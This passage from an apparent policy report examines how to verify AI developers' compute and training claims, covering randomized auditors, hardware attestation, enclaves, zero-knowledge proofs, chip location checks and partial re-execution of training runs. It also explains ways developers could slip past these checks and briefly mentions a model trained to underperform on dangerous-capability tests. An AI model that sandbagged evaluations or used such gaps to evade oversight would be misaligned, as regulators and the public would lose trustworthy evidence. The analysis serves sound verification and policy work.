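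- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

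The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. This improvement was modest, but the researchers had changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. A fixed fee might have done little without back-checks, or the back-checks might have been enough on their own. The result also depended on a regulator that could punish or even close a factory after an honest report.

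*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution. Gujarat's regulator inspected a random group of factories about twice as often as usual. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution barely fell. Extra visits to ordinary factories changed little because the regulator was already sending inspectors to the factories it suspected most, and it kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. If BIS gets its 40 officers, it should probably let them follow their suspicions rather than fill a quota of visits, and keep a smaller number of random checks to find violations they didn't suspect.

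### When companies keep a promise to check themselves

Evidence from the US suggests that outside surveillance also affects self-regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to police themselves. Those sites were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record.

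This pattern is useful for judging AI commitments, although it doesn't come from an experiment, since regulators don't pick the sites they watch at random. On this evidence, the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are more likely to keep their commitments because they faced no explicit penalty for refusing, but less likely to because their training is under little routine surveillance. Short and Toffel's results also give some reason to expect less from Megaspeed's promised census of chips, because the company announced it during a criminal investigation.

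In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited the same factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. Auditors may have been lenient toward suppliers who paid them, or better factories may be more willing to pay for their own audits. Given the evidence from Gujarat, leniency seems more likely.

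### Who would choose, pay and check a data centre's auditor?

At present, the answer to the first two questions is usually the company itself. BIS forbids laboratories that test chips bound for China from having a financial stake in the deal. In Gujarat, however, most of the problems came from auditors who owned no part of the factory but wanted to be hired again.

Under a scheme modelled on Gujarat's, a regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each site. Compute providers would pay into a common pool to fund the audits, perhaps in proportion to the chips they hold. A second team would repeat part of the audit at a random sample of sites.

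If 100 large sites each needed a $2 million audit, the pool would have to raise $200 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the audits at half the cost would add $20 million, or 10%. Suppose a lenient report on a provider would bring the auditor $1 million in other business, and exposure would cost it $10 million in future work from the pool. The auditor's expected loss would exceed its gain only if the chance of exposure were above 10%. With one audit in five repeated, the second team would therefore have to catch more than half of the lenient reports it checks.

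Catching false reports will be harder than it was in Gujarat. A factory is usually still emitting smoke when the second team arrives, but a training run may have finished months before. The second team can recount the chips, but to check how a provider used them in March, it needs unaltered records from that month. The pool should therefore require sites to send an outside party a copy of their usage logs as they record them, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Neither would detect entries that were false when the operator wrote them.

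Providers could reasonably object to randomly assigned auditors, since an auditor might see customers' secrets or work for a rival. The regulator could let providers reject one auditor if they give a reason, and have auditors work on site and take away only totals. It would also need to stop auditors from selling other services to companies they could be assigned to audit. If only three firms qualify and all of them consult for the same cloud providers, choosing one at random does very little to make the audit independent.

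Back-checks would be a good use of the new BIS officers. Private auditors would do the long counts, and officers would repeat a few of them without warning, if the host country agrees. For sites in the United States, Illinois could try back-checks when its annual audits of developers begin in 2028, though a developer's audit would also have to cover its cloud provider's records.

### Grading the assurance

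A company can truthfully say that an independent auditor has examined it whether the audit took a week or a year. To make such differences clear, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and say the higher levels need further research.

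Published levels would help a customer or regulator notice when a company had bought a weaker audit than its competitors. The proposal covers developers' safety and security practices broadly. For a claim about computing power, comparable grades might run as follows:

| Depth of audit | What the auditor does | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reads the provider's records and interviews staff | The provider has a sensible system for keeping records |
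| Moderate | Counts chips against serial numbers from the manufacturer | The declared chips were at the site on that day |
| High | Matches chip time against bills, power readings and declared jobs for the whole period | Little chip time at this site is unexplained |
| Highest | Watches continuously, with measurements the provider can't alter | No large undeclared run took place at this site |

Even the highest grade of audit covers only the sites the auditor knows about. The grade describes how thoroughly the auditor looked rather than how well the company did, so a provider could fail an audit of the highest grade.

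### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for closer oversight by third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

An evaluator who is on site during a training run has a large advantage over an auditor who arrives afterwards. Staff can't easily prepare for an evaluator who is always there, and the evaluator can ask the people running a cluster why it is busy while the run is under way. This could close some of the gap between two chip counts, if the evaluator can see cluster schedules as well as finished models. An evaluator who sees only the models would learn about dangerous abilities but might never learn of a run that the company chose not to disclose.

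Auditors who work alongside a company's engineers for years may become reluctant to write a damaging report about them, as the supplier audits suggest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with the same problem for decades by moving the resident inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants to other sites after some years. The plants' owners fund much of this work through fees, but the commission employs the inspectors and decides where they go. An AI company could similarly pay for evaluators whom it can neither choose nor dismiss.

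Progress since September has consisted mostly of written statements and commitments, namely Anthropic's share-offering document and the December deadline by which the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors. An external auditor need not be embedded, so a company could meet that deadline without keeping the September pledge. A simple public notice would settle whether it had done both, if it listed the evaluator's name, start date, employer and access, and who can end the appointment.

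### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Few auditors probably understand large AI clusters, and developers can probably pay those who do far more than an audit firm could. BIS itself asks Congress for only dozens of engineers. Lowering the standard for auditors would still be a poor solution, because less experienced teams reported fewer violations in the supplier audits.

Regulators would need fairly few auditors if they began with the sites that could host the largest runs. Suppose there are 100 such sites and each audit takes four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. If each auditor can spend 40 weeks a year on audits, auditing every site in a year would take 60 people. Repeating a fifth of the audits in full would raise this to 72. By comparison, the US defence certification programme needed outside assessments for roughly 120,000 contractors.

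Most of the 72 auditors wouldn't have to be AI researchers. Accountants and data-centre engineers can match serial numbers, bills and electricity records, and each team might need only one person who knows how training jobs behave. Audits of what a model can do, or of what data went into it, need much scarcer skills, so it makes sense to start with audits of chip time. The auditors would still have to work largely from logs produced by the operator's own machines, and being independent wouldn't help them tell whether those machines recorded the right numbers.

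## Can signed hardware records or cryptographic proofs replace a provider's word?

Auditors would have less need to trust an operator's logs if the chips signed their own records, because altering an entry would invalidate the signature. Some recent AI chips can do part of this through hardware attestation. Chip makers developed the feature mainly to let customers rent a cloud company's machines without exposing their data to it. An auditor would use it to check the company that owns the machines, which is harder because that company can physically open them.

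### How hardware attestation works

The details vary between makers, but the process usually has four steps:

1. In the factory, the maker puts a secret key inside the chip, where software can't read it. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to recognise signatures made with the secret one.
2. When the machine starts, the chip measures its software by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
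3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the software's hash and sometimes other data, such as the hash of a model.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the software's hash with a list of programs it has approved.

The random number stops the prover from reusing an old report. If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that this software was running on this chip when the chip signed the report. Somebody still has to read the software beforehand to work out what it does, because the hash of an unknown program shows only that the program hasn't changed.

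Each signed report covers one chip. Suppose a provider has 20,000 H100s and supplies valid reports from 18,000 of them, all running an approved program that counts operations. The reports are good evidence about those 18,000 chips, but they would not show computation on the other 2,000, which could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 146 days at 40% utilisation.

The chip also can't verify that its inputs are true. If the approved program copies a job description that the operator typed, a record labeled "weather forecast" will carry a valid signature even when the job is a training run. A program that counts the operations itself makes it much harder for the operator to lie. An auditor should therefore ask which parts of a signed record the machine measured and which parts a person typed.

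### Testing a model without seeing it

The most developed use of these methods is checking claims about finished models. Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but outsiders often can't confirm the scores because the developer keeps the model secret. The auditor may also want to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train on them.

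*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. The enclave first proves by hardware attestation that it is running the agreed software. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs a report that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone can look up the report in a public log. A customer who later uses the model through another enclave can check that it is the model the auditor tested.

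Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They compressed the model to fit in the enclave and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor running the same compressed model, and with an Nvidia L40S chip running the uncompressed one.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | AI chip |
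|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | About 15 hours | About 14 hours | About 8 minutes |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. An ordinary processor without the enclave already cost about 22 times as much, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system using AI chips that have a built-in protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times. They had to use an ordinary processor partly because that mode did not yet work across several chips.

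Even the prototype is affordable for benchmarks. A test of 10 million tokens would cost $580. One enclave would need two months to finish it, but the auditor could split the work among many. No developer, however, will pay five times as much for a $100 million training run.

A verified score also doesn't show how much computation or what data went into training the model. If the developer trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, the enclave will still sign a valid report of the misleading score.

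### Signing the training record

A developer could instead sign an account of how it made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a record that lists the datasets and their versions, the training code, the supporting software, the main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. Some of these are recorded only as hashes, so the details can stay private. The issuer signs the record together with the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach it to a different model. Before a company lets a downloaded model into its systems, an automatic gate checks the signature and the evidence, then allows, quarantines or blocks the file.

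With these records, an auditor could tell if a developer that signed one in March produced a different dataset in September and claimed to have used it all along, because the hashes wouldn't match. The developer would also find it hard to deny having made the statement, which would help a regulator bring a case for deception.

But the developer signs the record, and no chip confirms it. A developer that leaves half of its data off the list can still sign the shorter list. The record is therefore still a self-certification, though it is hard to change later. Tan and colleagues are mainly worried about outsiders who tamper with models on public download sites, and signatures address that problem better than they address dishonesty by the developer. Their position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

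The proposed fields also wouldn't let anyone calculate the size of a run, because they leave out the number of chips and their utilisation. A regulator could easily ask for both, but would still rely on the developer to report them correctly.

### Receipts from a second processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hardware do the counting. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can monitor everything going in and out. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

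The guarantee processor issues signed receipts, which record what the chip processed and how much computation it contributed to each result. In the earlier example of a run on 20,000 H100s for 90 days, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The chips send their receipts along with the intermediate results they exchange, and the processors add up the contributions to get 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the finished model. The developer can then give a regulator a summary receipt showing that the total is less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

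This would fix two weaknesses in cloud providers' own records. A developer that split the run among seven providers would pass the receipts from one to the next along with the half-trained model, so the last provider's total would include the other six shares. If a run continued an earlier one, the total would include the earlier run too, because the receipts go back to the random numbers with which the first run began. All seven providers would need the equipment. If a model arrived without receipts, the verifier would have to treat its history as unknown.

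The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data, which an auditor could later check against the original data. To support a completeness claim, a site's receipts would have to account for all the computing its chips could have done, which is compute accounting using records produced by the hardware.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might hide extra computation in training data, for example by using text written by another large model, though they think this is probably solvable. A harder case is a system made of several separately trained networks. Each chip would process only one modest network and could not detect that it was part of a larger system. They suggest that developers also report basic facts about their runs, so that a regulator can notice many similar runs happening together. No receipt can show how someone used the result, since a search for security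 flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues expected the full design's physical security and verification methods to take several years. Early versions might use existing chip features, a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras to protect the building. They also consider occasional inspections a practical necessity at first, so even supporters of this approach don't expect it to replace human auditors soon.

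### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping the private numbers hidden. For a finished model, it might prove that the model with a certain published hash gave a certain answer, without revealing the parameters. For a training run, it would prove that the declared method, applied to the declared data and starting parameters, produced the final model. The verifier relies on mathematics and doesn't have to trust a key that a chip maker installed.

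The difficulty with cryptographic proofs is the time they take to produce. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviews the existing systems. One takes about an hour to prove a single use of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. A faster one takes just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion. For training, the best result in the paper is about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. A frontier run has millions of steps, and proving one million at that speed would take about eight years if one machine proved them in turn.

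Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run cryptographically would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove. Existing proofs also use exact arithmetic, while AI chips round their results at every step, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers can avoid most of this computation by proving only a sample of steps. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting parameters and training method before the run, and hashes of intermediate results during it. An auditor's device on the network cables would separately record hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that its declared method produced both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.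 The idea borrows from partial re-execution, but the auditor never sees the model.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, not including the cost of producing the proofs. Most of the overhead comes from forcing the chips to give exactly the same result every time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Nobody has measured the total on a large run. One common way of dividing a model among chips could be much more expensive, because the settings that make it repeatable currently cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose fixing this with custom software that doesn't exist yet.

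In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast that their own proposal would have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. They list thirteen open problems that stand in the way. The first version also wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest models now do. They say covering these would take additions rather than a redesign. Given how much is missing, 36 months looks optimistic for anything a regulator could use on a typical frontier model.

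The auditor's device is essential to the scheme. The paper acknowledges that, without an independent witness, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. Even this scheme therefore requires someone from outside to enter the building and attach equipment to the cables.

### What signal delay shows about location

Location is a simpler matter, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes a time *t*, the distance *d* can't be more than

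*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 km. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly and cables seldom run straight, so the true distance is usually well below the limit.

Suppose a chip should be in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and it answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could put another machine in Johor to pass messages on, but that machine would still have to wait for the signature from Shenzhen. Delaying the reply makes a chip look farther away than it is, and nobody can make it look closer without copying the key out of the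 chip.

The result's usefulness depends on geography. The same 4 milliseconds from a landmark in Hanoi would prove almost nothing, because the area within 600 km of Hanoi includes a good part of southern China. Petrie and colleagues expect precision to be typically country-level, and much better if the landmark is very close. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, as putting the limit at about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to identify most countries but not a building.

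Repeated checks could still show where chips go after inspectors visit. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and assigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is enough power for roughly 98,000 H100s, excluding cooling. Any chips at the site presumably had to be moved, and a weekly signal would have shown at least which country they ended up in.

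### From optional software to a condition of sale

Nvidia already has software that does some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly so that customers could monitor their own chips. A small program on the customer's servers sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and the system estimates location partly from network delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with three generations of chips but includes hardware attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest generation, so for those chips a verifier has to rely more on the customer's servers.

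In early November 2026 the software was still optional, except for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone is thought to have imported. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for ignoring it.

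Congress may make something like this compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported advanced chips have been diverted. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant.

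The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Democratic congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

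The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill's text had changed little but was still unpublished, and that both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

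Passing the Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily make chips signal their location, because the bill as drafted would also accept site inspections or attestations by the company. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method. Inspections need only be "periodic", and Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for a visit on a known date. So a law meant to verify where chips are could accept another signed statement from the company that has them. That would be a poor choice, since CSET found that location signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

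### False alarms, privacy and the chip maker

Honest operators will sometimes fail a location check because networks slow down, servers break, and chips spend weeks in storage. If 100,000 chips had to report every day and one in a thousand failed to, officials would have 100 failures to look into each day. Checking each chip several times and keeping the fastest reply would remove many of these, because a slow reply shows only that the chip might be far away. Repeated checks wouldn't help when a power failure cuts off a whole building, so the sensible response to a missed check is to call the operator.

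False alarms would matter much more if a missed check shut the chip down. Petrie and colleagues discuss such restrictions, but neither Nvidia's software nor the Chip Security Act would impose them. Infobae points out that under the bill officials could locate a diverted chip but couldn't disable it.

Operators also worry about who will see the data. A foreign cloud company may not want an American supplier, or the US government, to have a running inventory of its servers. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that Fleet Intelligence is neither a satellite locator inside the chip nor a remote off switch. The program on the customer's servers is open source, so customers can see what it collects, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the readings once these reach its cloud service. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more private method, in which the chip measures its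 own distance from the landmark and reveals only that it is in a permitted area.

The objection about trust in the chip maker is harder to answer, because hardware attestation is only as reliable as the maker's certificate. A maker that kept copies of the keys, or certified chips it had never made, could produce false reports that pass every check. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, as it did at Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but outsiders can't test that claim.

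Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave could expose the model. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the chip designs and having experts take apart a sample of chips to confirm that they match. That might satisfy rival governments, which are otherwise unlikely to accept an American company's certificate, but chip makers would have to reveal far more than they do now.

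Attackers with physical access have broken some kinds of protected hardware. If a software update fixes the flaw, the verifier can stop accepting reports from machines running the old version. If no update fixes it, the verifier needs seals, cameras or visits to show that nobody has opened the machine.

### Somebody must require the report

An operator that gains nothing from hardware attestation can leave it switched off, and a chip smuggled into China won't run Nvidia's software. The sign of trouble will therefore usually be a missing report rather than a suspicious one. Officials need a list of all the chips that should be reporting and people with time to investigate those that aren't. Nvidia could supply the list from its sales records. The investigations would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had about a dozen officers abroad in 2025, or to Nvidia's own staff.

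Nvidia's requirement is also a commercial decision that it can reverse. A law would be harder to withdraw, but the Chip Security Act concerns only where chips are and wouldn't require anyone to record what they train. A regulator would have to ask for those records. The European Commission, for example, could accept signed operation counts as evidence for a developer's declared total, and question developers more closely if they don't have such counts. Honest developers would then have a reason to buy the equipment.

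Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to check the licence before connecting. Petrie and colleagues explain that a licence that expires works better than an order to stop, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and can block the order but can't forge a renewal. A chip that received no messages would stop working when its licence expired, without anyone having to find it. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down any data centre they disliked, so Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several governments, or letting unlicensed chips keep running small jobs.

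## Can an outsider check a training run by repeating or measuring it?

Most chips in use today can't produce signed receipts or check a licence. An outsider can still check a training run by repeating parts of it on other machines, or by measuring a site with equipment the operator doesn't control. Repeating part of a run tests whether the developer described it truthfully. It can't reveal a second, undisclosed run, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the site's chip time and look for undeclared sites.

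### Repeating part of a run

The obvious check would be to train the whole model again, but Shavit explains why this wouldn't work. It would cost as much as the original run, the developer would have to reveal its data and code, and small differences between machines would gradually pull the two models apart. He builds instead on Proof-of-Learning, a method that researchers devised to establish who trained a model. Partial re-execution, the version a regulator could use, has three steps:

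1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model. It gives the verifier hashes of the checkpoints, the data and the settings, so that it can't change them later.
2. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

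The developer must hand over the hashes before it can know which segments the verifier will pick. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, draws the segments using a number that doesn't exist until the hashes are handed over, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The scientist can then delete every checkpoint that the draw didn't select. This matters for large models because 100,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each would take up 100 petabytes.

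To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit suggests running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real data there, and the verifier learns only whether the data matched the hashes and whether the repeated segments produced the expected results.

A developer could also keep every run below a legal threshold by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers produced by a known formula, so that the verifier could recognise a starting point that was already partly trained.

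### How close is close enough?

Two honest runs of the same segment will rarely give exactly the same model. Chips round their results, and thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. A chip that kept three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 and get 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a training run has trillions of such sums.

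The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error relative to how far the model moved during the segment:

*e* = ‖*R* − *E*‖ ÷ ½(‖*R* − *S*‖ + ‖*E* − *S*‖)

*S* is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *E* is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and *R* is the end checkpoint the verifier gets by repeating the segment. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of parameters. The segment passes if *e* is below the tolerance.

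Suppose the original and repeated segments both move 10 units from the start and finish 0.2 units apart, an error of 2%. If the developer secretly trained on extra data that shifted its endpoint by 2 units, the error would be about 20%. A tolerance of 5% would separate the two cases. The verifier can choose the tolerance by repeating honest segments several times and measuring how much the results vary.

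A strict tolerance leads to false accusations, but a loose one makes cheating easier to hide. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect some very small changes to the parameters, which could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

Researchers disagree about whether developers could avoid the problem by making their runs exactly repeatable. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact repetition is difficult in training software optimised for speed, so it compares gradients (the corrections that training makes to the parameters) and sets the tolerance from experiments. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, argues that operators can make inference exactly repeatable by recording a few settings, such as how many requests the chips handled together. A reader objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software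 would prevent an exact match. The author replied that repeatable results are already the norm, at least for inference. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder. The claims at issue here are about training, and the author conceded in a reply to someone else that it probably makes sense to start with inference and audit finished models until training checks are ready.

### How far the experiments have got

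Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, using four Nvidia A40 chips and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also analysed published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, their GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 1.5 million times higher.

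They also found a test that uses less computing power and doesn't require retraining. For a short while after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint does best on the data that the developer says came just before it. Testing 1% of the data and checking the data's order took 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. Repeating suspicious segments of the training takes additional computing power.

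The researchers then faked training records in several ways. The low-compute test exposed a record that joined two different runs, and another that used invented checkpoints to hide the join. It could also flag segments where the developer might have skipped some of the declared data, though the verifier would have to repeat those segments to confirm it. It couldn't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Repeating the segment did detect undeclared data, even when the researchers added only 5% from a different source. But a developer that adds a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape both tests.

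A more serious limitation concerns reinforcement learning. To stop developers from inventing a false training history afterwards, Choi and colleagues require them to derive the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. In reinforcement learning, there is no complete dataset to hash at the start because the model produces much of its own data during training.

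Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, later tested a system on larger language models, with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The system records a fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random selection of updates. On the largest model, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If cost rises in proportion to training time, that would add up to $19 million to a $100 million run.

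Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter the disguised program that runs on its machines and signs these records. That may be reasonable for academic researchers, whose honesty is the main concern of *Training Witnesses*, but it is harder to justify for a company that controls the hardware and stands to gain billions from a hidden run.

### How many segments must a verifier repeat?

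If 1% of the segments are false and repeating a false segment always exposes it, repeating 100 random segments has a 63% chance of catching at least one false one, and repeating 300 has a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 repeats to reach 95%. For a given share of false segments, the number of repeats needed doesn't depend on the size of the run, which is the main advantage of sampling. The same formula applies to replica servers in a warehouse.

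The computing needed to repeat segments of a run depends on how long each segment is. A run on 20,000 chips for 90 days takes 1.8 million chip-days. If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints, each segment takes 180 chip-days, and repeating 300 of them takes 54,000 chip-days. That is 3% of the original run, or 600 chips for 90 days. With 100,000 checkpoints, the verifier would need only 60 chips for the same period to repeat 300 segments.

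Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. On these figures, repeating segments is practical if the developer can save checkpoints often without slowing the run too much. The verifier also needs machines that can reproduce the training. When the original hardware is rare or secret, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals, until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check.

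### Accounting for the rest of the site

A developer could pass all these tests on its declared run while training another model at the same site. Showing that it declared every run therefore also requires accounting for all the computing power at the site.

Suppose a site has 20,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, they could supply 14.4 million chip-hours, and the operator's declarations account for most of them:

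| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run, with segments repeated | 9.0 |
| Declared inference | 3.2 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.2 |
| Unexplained | 1.0 |
| Total | 14.4 |

At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the largest run that could fit into the unexplained time is

10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about a seventh of the EU's threshold. The verifier can therefore conclude that nobody completed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that month's unexplained time. But a developer can pause a run and resume it later. If a million chip-hours go unexplained every month, a hidden run could pass the threshold after just over seven months, so the verifier has to carry the remainder forward instead of starting from zero each month.

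The declared jobs can also hide computation. Suppose the operator says its training run achieved 30% of peak speed, when it actually achieved 40%. The work would have taken only 6.75 million of the declared 9 million chip-hours, leaving 2.25 million for something else. Together with the unexplained million chip-hours, this is enough for 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, and a hidden run would pass the threshold in just over two months. Repeating segments wouldn't reveal this, because the declared run really happened. Baker and colleagues say that how to estimate the best utilisation a job could achieve is one of the problems researchers still need to solve.

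*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler version for cloud companies. The provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. Because this is fairly intrusive, it could be limited to large customers in places with a high risk of restricted uses. The comparison adds little when the provider is also the developer.

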